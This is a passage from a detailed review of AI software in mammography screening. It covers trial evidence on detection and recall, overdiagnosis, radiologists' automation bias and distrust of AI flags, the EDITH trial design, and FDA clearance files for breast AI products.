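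The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). In a trial of this size, that is about 30 more cancers. However, recalls rose by 14.8% (interval 9.0% to 20.6%), so the AI strategy failed the non-inferiority test on recall. The increase in recalls is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the whole interval lies above zero.

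The increases in cancers detected and women recalled both came from 2D digital mammograms. With these, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose by 1.3%. If this means percentage points, as seems likely, the service recalled about eight more women for each additional cancer it found. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall stayed about the same, while the workload fell by 65.5%. A clinic could reasonably accept the results for one type of image but not the other.

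The rise in recalls is also a reason to be cautious about modelled results. When Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would happen if the German service stopped reading the examinations that the AI tagged normal, recalls fell by 15% and the gain in detection was almost unchanged. In the Spanish trial, which tested a similar arrangement in live screening, recalls rose by about as much. The products, countries and thresholds differed, so the contrast doesn't prove the German calculation wrong. But Eisemann and colleagues assumed that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as before. Radiologists who know that the software has removed the easy ones may become more suspicious of the rest.

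A randomised trial can measure how many interval cancers occur when a service uses only the AI strategy, but a paired trial can't, because every woman receives both readings. Researchers can count the cancers that the AI strategy missed and standard reading found, but a cancer that only the AI strategy found can no longer become an interval cancer.

### Overdiagnosis and the choice of outcome

All three studies found more cancers with AI, but finding more cancers is not always good for women. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The woman gains nothing from the diagnosis and may have surgery, radiotherapy or years of drug treatment because of it. Nobody can tell which women have been overdiagnosed, so researchers estimate how common it is by comparing groups.

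The concern is strongest in the German results. DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, and invasive cancer from 4.8 to 5.2. More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant on its own. The rate of the slowest-growing grade of invasive cancer rose, while the rate of the fastest-growing grade fell. Older CAD had also led radiologists to find more DCIS without improving their accuracy.

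Some DCIS becomes invasive, so finding it early may prevent a more dangerous cancer later. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the increase. Of the 204 cancers that radiologists found after an alert, 142 were already invasive. The researchers planned to follow the women for two to three years to see whether later cancers became rarer.

MASAI already has two years of follow-up, and its figures allow a rough check. If sensitivity is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, then:

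Cancers found at screening = interval cancers × sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)

Screening found cancer in about 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Adding the interval cancers brings the totals to about 8.0 and 6.7. Two large random groups should contain almost the same number of women with cancer, so the AI group's surplus of about 1.2 per 1,000 needs an explanation. Part of it could be chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found without AI at the next screen, about two years later. Others may be overdiagnosed. The trial results don't yet show how much each contributes, because interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000 while screen-detected cancers rose by 1.4.

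Sensitivity can't rule out overdiagnosis either, because overdiagnosed cancers count as successes and finding more of them raises sensitivity. Gommers and colleagues report that AI improved sensitivity for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer. The in-situ result isn't evidence against overdiagnosis. Women rarely notice in-situ cancers between screens, so very few appear as interval cancers. Sensitivity for in-situ cancer is therefore close to 100% however many the readers find.

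Each outcome has its own drawback:

| Outcome | Earliest results | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detection rate | Within months | Counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a success |
| Sensitivity | After the screening interval | Rises with overdiagnosis, though it also counts interval cancers |
| Interval cancer rate | After the screening interval | Requires a very large trial because the cancers are rare |
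| Cancers found at the next screen | After the next round | Hard to interpret if the groups have different kinds of screening in that round |
| Deaths from breast cancer | After many years | Requires an even larger trial |

None of the three studies has shown an effect on deaths, and a study that could would be hard to design. UK breast screening covers about 2.1 million women a year and prevents about 1,300 deaths, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. If AI increased that benefit by a tenth, it would prevent roughly one more death for every 16,000 women screened.

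The lack of mortality data is therefore a poor reason to reject AI altogether, especially where it replaces some human reading without worse results, but it is a reason to distrust claims that AI saves lives. For decisions in the next few years, the most informative measures are probably the interval cancer rate and the number, size and stage of cancers found at the next screen, taken together. If AI leads to earlier diagnosis of dangerous cancers, large and advanced cancers should become less common.

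### Whether the results apply elsewhere

MASAI tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes these limits in the Science Media Centre Spain article and adds that the readers had moderate to high experience. The trial also collected no data on race or ethnicity. In a service with less experienced staff, using one reader instead of two for most examinations could be riskier, because no second reader would be there to correct a beginner's mistake.

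PRAIM included mammography machines from five manufacturers and did not exclude any radiologist for lack of experience. Detection was higher with AI in every age group, at every level of breast density and in every screening round group. But the researchers did not compare experienced and inexperienced radiologists, and they too tested only one company's software.

Evidence on other products is mostly similar. Eisemann and colleagues cite ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which one radiologist and AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. In Scotland, the Aberdeen group that had trouble with Mia's thresholds later used Mia in live screening. SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) reports that AI raised detection there by 10.4% and could reduce the workload by more than 30%. Mia's developer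 helped run that evaluation.

This agreement makes it unlikely that the benefit is limited to one product or country. But it doesn't show that every product has the benefit, so a company whose system has never had a live trial can't rely on the results of one that has.

The results are hardest to apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, because MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC all compared AI with double reading. Much of the work saved in MASAI came from dropping the second reader for low-scoring examinations, which a clinic with single reading cannot do. Such a clinic can use AI to assist its only reader, which adds a cost and may save little time, or let the software clear examinations without a person reading them.

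The effect on accuracy is also uncertain. A single reader misses cancers that a second would have caught, so AI could help more in the United States than in Europe. But American radiologists already recall women at several times the roughly 2% rate in MASAI, and older CAD made them recall more. Present software is much better than older CAD, but an American clinic needs results from a trial that uses single reading as the comparison before it can assume that AI will increase detection without more false alarms.

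### EDITH, the NHS trial

A larger trial began recruiting in England in November 2026. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) has £10 million in funding and is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Cambridgeshire is the first area to take part, and the team plans to include about 30 sites across the UK. The ISRCTN entry gives a target of 660,000 women, or about 220,000 in each of three groups:

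- In the control group, two people read each mammogram without AI.
- In the second-reader group, one person reads the mammogram and AI takes the place of the other reader.
- In the triage group, AI scores the mammogram first. One person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and those with very high scores always go to arbitration.

The team randomises clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone who attends the same clinic on the same day is in the same group. This is easier for staff to organise but makes the results slightly less precise, because women who attend together are likely to share a machine and readers. Every centre uses all three arrangements, so differences between centres should not favour any of them.

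The analysis also includes women whose mammograms the software can't read. Two people read these mammograms, but the women still count in their assigned group. The results will therefore describe what happens to everyone who attends. Women can opt out. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) also describes a short set-up period at each centre, when two people read every mammogram and may also look at the AI's result.

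The main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers consider one more cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain and will accept no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. That recall limit is strict, since an early analysis of MASAI, cited by Eisemann and colleagues, found an increase from 2.0% to 2.2%, which is right at the limit, and the increase on 2D mammograms in the Spanish trial was apparently several times larger. If about 4% of women in the control group are recalled, the margin of error for the difference will be roughly 1.2 per 1,000, so an AI group could have at most about 0.8 more recalls per 1,000 than the control group and still meet the limit.

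The registry entry is less clear about the detection test. Taken literally, it requires the team to show a gain of at least one cancer per 1,000, not merely a gain above zero. With a margin of error of about 0.6, the observed gain would have to be about 1.6, more than in either MASAI or PRAIM. The researchers may instead mean that the trial is large enough to detect a gain of one per 1,000. A published analysis plan should make clear which they mean before the results arrive.

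EDITH should settle whether either use of AI finds more cancers in British screening at an acceptable recall rate, and what each costs. It may also show whether AI reduces interval cancers. At the English rate of about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the trial would have about a 60% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in each AI group, or slightly less after allowing for the grouping by clinic day. That is a much better chance than MASAI had, but EDITH could still miss a real benefit of this size.

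The trial also uses more than one AI product, and each centre is randomly assigned one. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*, which describes the original plan, mentions five. With about six centres per product, it would be hard to tell whether a difference in results came from the product or the centre. The team therefore plans to run the participating companies' systems on stored mammograms from the trial to find out which works best with each make of machine. That comparison will be fairer because all the systems will read the same images, but it will not show how radiologists respond to each system.

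The EDITH trial can't show whether software can safely clear examinations alone, because at least one person reads every mammogram. It treats tomosynthesis as something the AI can't read, and it has no group with a single human reader and no AI, which is the comparison American clinics need. It also won't quickly relieve staff shortages. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that the NHS still needs more radiologists now.

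The first analysis will cover only detection and recall. According to the registry entry, recruitment will run until November 2028, and the final analysis will come after a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up. Full interval cancer results are therefore unlikely before late 2031. Until then, MASAI is the main randomised evidence on interval cancers for services that want to reduce double reading.

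## Arranging human oversight of AI readings

In all the live trials described above, people decided which women to recall. This protects women only if readers notice the software's errors and act on its correct warnings, and both can be tested. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, describes both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against the evidence in view, and algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject what the machine reports. Correcting one can worsen the other, because greater trust in the software is likely to make readers follow its errors as well as its correct results. A clinic therefore needs to know which mistake its own readers tend to make.

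### When readers accept a wrong result

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had prepared. The suggested BI-RADS category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. It was wrong for 12 of the next 40.

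| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic would lead to unnecessary recalls.

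The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but its figures don't predict how often this happens in screening or how many cancers would be missed as a result. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. A wrong grade also doesn't always change the decision to recall. The table compares readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings, so the right suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column.

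*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a stronger effect of experience in a similar experiment on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the software had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

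Software can miss cancers as well as raise false alarms. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of error using a real product, Lunit's software. Ten NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with the software six weeks later. The team had chosen the cases so that the software missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

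On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (between five and six) with it. An eye tracker also recorded slightly fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second on these images. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

On the false alarms, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software marked three spots, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

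Both results have another possible explanation. In each case, readers recalled fewer women in the second round, which was always the one with AI. If they had simply become more reluctant to recall women, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen in the same way. A study that randomised the order of the rounds could separate the two explanations.

In the earlier example of 60 cancers, the AI flagged 48 and missed 12. At the rates Taib and colleagues measured, a reader would find about 8.5 of those 12 cancers without AI and 4.7 with it. If the effect is real, the software's marks would have to help the reader find about four more of the 48 it flagged to make up for the loss.

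The researchers advise companies to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding marks, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Lowering the software's threshold reduces misses only by adding marks, so a company has to improve the software to follow both pieces of advice.

When the software is right, its influence on where radiologists look is useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms with and without AI while an eye tracker followed their gaze. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), they detected cancer more accurately with AI and gave more of their attention to suspicious areas.

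Several ways to keep readers from accepting wrong AI results have been proposed, but there is little evidence for them. In an RSNA article, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching readers how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped. Sánchez also warns that an explanation the software produces after reaching its result may increase trust without helping a doctor tell right results from wrong ones.

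### When people reject a right result

In the NHS arbitration study, the opposite error did more damage. Warren and colleagues used past examinations of 45,602 women from two London centres to compare the two people who had originally read each mammogram with a pair made up of the first of those people and Google's AI system. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration of either pair's readings, two of 22 study readers made a new decision. The 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases in all.

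The arbitrators saw the current and earlier mammograms, the first readers' notes and the boxes the AI had drawn, but not its scores. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before. For training, they watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 examples showing the AI's decision and the right answer.

The table shows the share of women whom at least one reader in the pair flagged before arbitration, and the share still recalled after it.

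| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The second and third rows cover 371 women whose cancers the service missed at the time. The hope is that AI as a second reader will catch such cancers. Before arbitration, the human and AI pair had flagged 124 of these women and the two humans 51. After arbitration, the numbers were 31 and 21, so the pair's lead had shrunk from 73 women to ten.

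Better arbitration could not have caught the cancer in all 73 women. The human and AI pair flagged 11.8% of women without cancer, and at that rate it would have flagged about 44 of the 371 even if none of their cancers had been detectable. The AI also often marked the wrong place in these women.

Distrust of software can't be the whole explanation either, because the arbitrators also rejected about three-fifths of the two humans' correct flags for these later cancers, compared with three-quarters of those from the human and AI pair. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a Swiss study of interval cancers, found a similar problem in screening without AI. Radiologists had noticed and discussed an abnormality at the earlier screen in 26.1% of the women. They had investigated about half of those women further and still not found the cancer.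 So a correct flag may not lead to a diagnosis even if arbitrators accept it.

The arbitrators' scepticism was also mostly justified. They overruled the AI's flag for 93 women with cancer and 2,307 without, so they were right in about 96% of these cases. Recalling every woman the AI flagged would have added about 25 false alarms for each extra woman with cancer. Of the women the arbitrators did recall in the AI arm, one in five had cancer. A service therefore needs a way to identify the women with cancer among those whose flags would be overruled, which telling readers to trust the AI more would not provide.

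Two findings from the study may help explain why arbitrators overruled these flags. The AI drew an average of 1.27 false boxes per examination in these 93 cases, compared with 0.52 in all examinations with cancer. The extra boxes may have distracted the readers or lowered their confidence in the correct one. Three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The AI did not use earlier images. If the arbitrators saw no change since the last screen, they may have concluded that the AI had flagged something harmless. That conclusion is often right but can be wrong for a slow-growing cancer.

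In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five answers. More than half considered it unreliable on calcifications, and more than half considered it unreliable on women with earlier images. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers build earlier images into the software, reduce false boxes, state what kind of lesion each box contains, and show a confidence value for it. Showing the confidence value may be the easiest change, because the system already calculates a score for each box but does not display it. They also suggest telling readers the eventual outcomes, so readers learn when the AI tends to be right. The study did not test any of these changes.

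### How much of the simulated gain survived

The companion study by Kelly and colleagues had predicted a large benefit from the same system. Replacing the second reader with AI on past scans raised the simulated cancer detection rate by 17.7% in services that arbitrate all recalls and by 20.2% in those that arbitrate only disagreements. But the team could model only how many cancers would reach arbitration and assessment, not what people would decide there.

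Once people did arbitrate, the rate rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two studies cover different sets of services, five in the simulation and two in the arbitration study, so one might suspect that the London centres were simply less favourable to AI. The London figures from before arbitration rule this out:

| Women with cancer flagged, of 723 | Two humans | Human and AI | Increase |
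|---|---|---|---|
| Before arbitration | 403 | 473 | 17% |
| After arbitration | 347 | 356 | 3% |

The simulated gain also appeared in London, but most of it disappeared when people made the decisions. Such a large loss is unlikely to be due to chance, since even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the gain after arbitration would be only about 7%. A buyer who sees a simulated gain from AI as a second reader should ask whether anyone arbitrated the cases.

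Arbitration also removed the extra false alarms, and the final recall rate was slightly lower with AI (3.9%) than without it (4.2%). The main benefit was therefore less reading, but how much less depended on the centre's rules. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that already reviewed every recall.

Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary reads. But under the same assumption, the numbers of reads and arbitrations they report give a reduction of about 34%, or 31% after including the women whose images the AI could not process. The 31% figure is close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated, and is probably safer for planning.

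The arbitrators in this study were new to AI and knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. Readers who use a system every day may learn which of its flags to take seriously. Detection rose in live use in Germany, Sweden and Spain, so the loss at arbitration does not happen everywhere. A clinic should still measure it for its own readers.

### Whether readers treat software differently from colleagues

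ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study of AI as a separate reader, provides evidence from live screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a consensus discussion considered every woman whom any of the three had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives these results for 54,991 women:

| Who flagged the woman | Share recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
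|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Women flagged only by the AI were about a third as likely to be recalled as those flagged by one radiologist, but those recalled were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The radiologists may have distrusted the software too much, or they may have picked out the few AI flags that showed an obvious cancer and correctly dismissed the rest. Multiplying the recall rate by the cancer rate among recalled women shows that the discussions found about ten cancers per 1,000 women flagged only by the AI and about five per 1,000 flagged by one radiologist. An AI flag therefore deserved at least as much attention as a single radiologist's. The researchers planned to count interval cancers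 among the dismissed women, which will show whether the radiologists dismissed too many.

One possible reason for the difference is that the software can't explain why it flagged a finding. Eisemann and colleagues note that in Germany the two initial readers take part in the consensus conference, so a radiologist who was suspicious can explain why. The AI provides only its marks and perhaps a score.

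In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists in Strasbourg act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists saw the first reader's marks and could accept, remove or add to them. The team randomly varied whether the marks came from an AI system or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which. Marks from both sources looked the same. One of the researchers works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI system.

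The second readers were more willing to correct the AI than to correct a colleague. With the correctness of the first opinion held equal, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15), mainly because the second readers removed more of the AI's false alarms. Telling them whether the first reader was a person or a machine raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. These percentages appear to be shares of all readings (roughly 60 and 84 out of 440) rather than of the first reader's errors.

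Even so, the final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first:

| | Human first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| First reader's specificity | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Final specificity | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Final accuracy | 85.0% | 80.8% |

These figures come from the results section. The abstract attributes the final AI-first figures to the AI alone, which makes the software look more specific than it was.

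The AI raised so many false alarms that the second readers could not remove enough of them. They also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers but no correct human marks. Without those dismissals, final sensitivity with AI first would have been about 92%, slightly higher than with a human first, assuming the cancers were split about equally between the two arrangements. Telling readers that the marks came from AI doesn't seem to have caused the dismissals, since seven happened when the reader knew and six when the reader didn't.

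The Strasbourg readers behaved in almost the opposite way to those studied by Dratsch and colleagues, plausibly because the two groups had learned to expect different things from the AI. The Strasbourg readers had received a summary of its accuracy and common errors, while those in the earlier experiment had just seen it give ten right answers in a row. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. Doctors do not seem to have one fixed attitude to software, so what a clinic tells and shows them can influence how they use it.

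The Strasbourg figures are a poor basis for predicting recall rates, because the readers had no earlier mammograms and two-fifths of the women had cancer. Recalculated for a screening population, the recall rates would be 16.8% when a human reads first and 20.8% when AI reads first, several times what European programmes aim for.

### Choosing an arrangement

An error is easiest to catch if someone has looked at the images without knowing the software's result. The common arrangements differ in whether anyone does:

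| Arrangement | If the AI misses a cancer | If the human reader misses a cancer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reads first, then sees the AI result | The reader may already have found it | An alert can prompt a second look | The reader dismisses a correct alert |
| AI marks visible from the start | The reader may find it, but the missing mark may reassure | A mark can draw attention to it | Readers search unmarked areas less carefully |
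| AI as a separate reader | A human who has not seen the AI result may find it | Arbitrators see the AI's flag | Arbitrators overrule a correct flag |
| No human for low-scoring examinations | Nobody can find it at that screen | Does not arise, as no human reads them | The AI's misses go unnoticed |

Showing the software's marks from the start is convenient, but the eye-tracking experiment suggests that it makes readers worse at finding what the software missed. Readers who record an opinion before seeing the marks form it independently of the software, as in the German alert system.

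Radiologists who read a mammogram before seeing the AI result can still be swayed by it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms and then saw the AI's output. Some changed their grade because the output showed something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than their own judgment. When only their confidence in the grade changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Clinics that have radiologists read first should therefore require them to give a reason based on the image before they withdraw a suspicion because of a conflicting AI result.

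Using AI as a separate reader also preserves an independent human opinion. The safest version adds the AI to two human readers instead of replacing one. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) did this for 15,356 women in Germany. The two radiologists found 105 cancers, and the AI's flags led to ten more. But consensus discussions rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838, or about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each additional cancer. All nine invasive cancers found only through the AI were of a slow-growing type, so some may be overdiagnosed.

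The radiologists found 13 cancers that the AI missed, including four triple-negative ones, which tend to be aggressive. Lehnen and colleagues calculate that one reader and the AI together would have flagged 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers, more than the two radiologists did, although the difference was not statistically significant. The study counted only cancers that a radiologist or the AI had flagged, so its figures exclude those that all of them missed.

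In the same data, the service would have missed four of the 115 cancers if it had relied on the software alone to clear every examination with a score of 7 or less out of 10. Three of the four were triple-negative. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate, but they show that a cancer in a low-scoring examination isn't necessarily harmless.

For a double-reading programme that is short of staff, the evidence favours replacing one of the two human readers with AI, hiding the AI's result from the other reader, and having arbitrators practise on examples of its correct and incorrect flags. A clinic with a single reader does better if that reader records an opinion before seeing the AI's result. Letting the AI clear examinations alone saves the most work but removes the only check on the cancers it misses, so a service that wants this should first have people read the examinations the AI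 would clear and count the cancers they find. These recommendations rest partly on small experiments. The EDITH trial should provide stronger evidence on AI as a second reader.

### Loss of skill and legal responsibility

Human oversight could weaken if readers lose practice. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly, in colonoscopy. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of examinations without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of examinations without AI in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients between the two periods could explain some of the fall. It is unknown whether mammography readers lose skill in the same way. An NHS service could watch for this by comparing its readers' unaided scores on the PERFORMS test sets from year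 to year.

Legal responsibility is also unsettled. Doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI result, or for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. In a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sánchez does not report that any of them concern breast screening. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and not to accept one merely because the software produced it.

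A doctor's signature may satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight even if nobody examined the images properly. Sánchez therefore suggests measuring how often clinicians overrule the software, but warns that the rate is hard to interpret. A rate near zero could mean that clinicians accept everything or that the software is very accurate. A high rate could mean that they are reading carefully or that they are tired of false alarms.

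### Testing oversight in a clinic

A clinic can learn more from cases where it already knows the answer. Before the system goes live, its readers should work through a set of past mammograms that includes four kinds of case:

- Cancers that the AI missed but a person could see. The share that readers find, with and without the AI result, shows whether missing marks make them less careful.
- Cancers that the AI flagged and the original readers missed. If arbitrators reject most of these, the detection gain from the developer's simulation will not appear in the clinic.
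- Normal examinations that the AI flagged, to show how many false alarms survive arbitration.
- Normal examinations that the AI did not flag, so that readers can't assume that every case is a trap.

Half of the readers should start with AI and half without it, and they should wait several weeks before seeing the same cases again. The clinic should report results by reader experience, since an average can hide a few readers who follow the AI almost every time. It should also keep teaching cases separate from test cases. Because the test set contains far more errors than daily work does, the clinic can use it to find a weakness or compare two ways of displaying the AI result, but not to predict how many cancers the service will miss.

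In live use, the software should record each reader's opinion before showing the AI result, then record that result and the final decision with its reason. The clinic can then count how often readers changed a right decision to a wrong one, and how often they did the opposite. It should also follow up women whose AI flags were dismissed by arbitrators. If many of them return with cancer in the place the AI marked, the arbitrators need better information or training. If almost none do, the arbitrators are dismissing flags correctly, and the clinic can consider a higher threshold so that fewer cases reach them.

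## Regulatory clearance and monitoring after installation

A regulator has usually cleared an AI system for sale by the time a clinic tests how its readers work with it. Clearance means that the company tested one version of the system for one stated use and that the regulator accepted the results. It doesn't establish how the system will perform on the clinic's machines or whether women will benefit. The clinic's machines, patients and staff also keep changing, so somebody has to measure the system's performance for as long as the clinic uses it.

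### How breast AI reaches the US market

Most companies use the 510(k) route, in which they show the FDA that a product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a product already legally on sale. The predicate can be the company's own previous version. A company with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category of device. The most demanding route, premarket approval, is for the highest-risk devices. Detection software for mammograms once needed premarket approval, but the FDA later moved it to a lower risk class, according to Ridley in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* counts 86 AI devices of all kinds that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo.

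An "FDA-authorised" breast AI product may not detect cancer at all. DenseBreast-info's *FDA-Approved AI Tools for Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) lists several that only measure breast density. Clairity's Allix5, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in May 2025, predicts a woman's future risk and is not intended to detect cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Products that do look for cancer fall into four categories, which the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* sets out with their legal codes:

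| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Marks suspicious places |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Scores a finding that the radiologist has picked out |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Marks suspicious places and scores them |
| Triage (CADt) | Moves suspicious examinations up the reading list |

Triage in the American sense changes only the order in which examinations are read, whereas in the Swedish MASAI trial it determined how many people read each one.

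The regulation for CADe/x software, which Innolitics reproduces, requires the company to measure how accurate the software is without a reader, including whether it marks the right place, and to show that readers do better with it. Companies usually show this by having a group of radiologists read the same past cases with and without the software. The gain can be small. In a reader study of Lunit INSIGHT DBT, a tomosynthesis product, Innolitics reports that the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.897 without AI to 0.915 with it, with a p-value of 0.0498, just below the usual limit of 0.05.

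Still, the FDA does scrutinize performance testing. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency looked back at several years of cleared submissions in one category of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. The FDA had put every one of them on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results.

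### Reading one clearance file

The FDA publishes a summary, usually written by the company, of each 510(k) submission. DeepHealth's Saige-Dx, which marks and scores findings on tomosynthesis examinations, shows how the evidence for a product builds up over several clearances. The 2022 and 2025 figures come from Innolitics, and the 2026 figures come from the FDA's clearance file (2026).

| Clearance | Study | Examinations or patients | With cancer |
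|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 18 radiologists | 240 | 100 |
| August 2025 | Software alone, 12 US sites | 2,002 | 259 |
| June 2026 | Software alone, Siemens machines added | 2,425 | Not given |
| June 2026 | Software alone, with earlier images | 684 | Not given |

All the cases came from past examinations. DeepHealth reports no new reader study for 2025 or 2026, and in 2025 it relied on the earlier one. The evidence that radiologists read better with Saige-Dx therefore appears to rest on 240 cases and an older version of the software.

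In its 2026 summary, DeepHealth states that both studies "met the pre-specified performance criteria" but gives no AUC, sensitivity or specificity. Without the number of cancers or sites, a buyer can't calculate a confidence interval or tell how varied the hospitals were.

The test on Siemens machines also had a weak main criterion. DeepHealth compared the AUC for the whole dataset with the AUC without the Siemens cases, which made up 21% of the dataset. If the Siemens share was similar among cancers and normal examinations, a fall of 0.05 in the AUC on Siemens images would lower the overall AUC by only about 0.01. The company reports similar trends across manufacturers but gives no figures. A clinic with Siemens machines should ask for the Siemens results separately. The study of earlier images included only Hologic and GE machines, and only 22 women with extremely dense breasts.

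Lunit published more detail for version 1.2 of its product, which the FDA (2026) cleared in March. The test used 3,277 examinations from four manufacturers' machines, and the AUC was 0.939. The published confidence intervals imply that about 1,470 of the examinations, or 45%, showed cancer. Users can choose between three thresholds, which would give these results in the earlier example of 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer:

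| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 91.1% | 77.6% | 55 | about 2,220 |
| 0.3 | 88.4% | 83.7% | 53 | about 1,620 |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 93.4% | 49 | about 650 |

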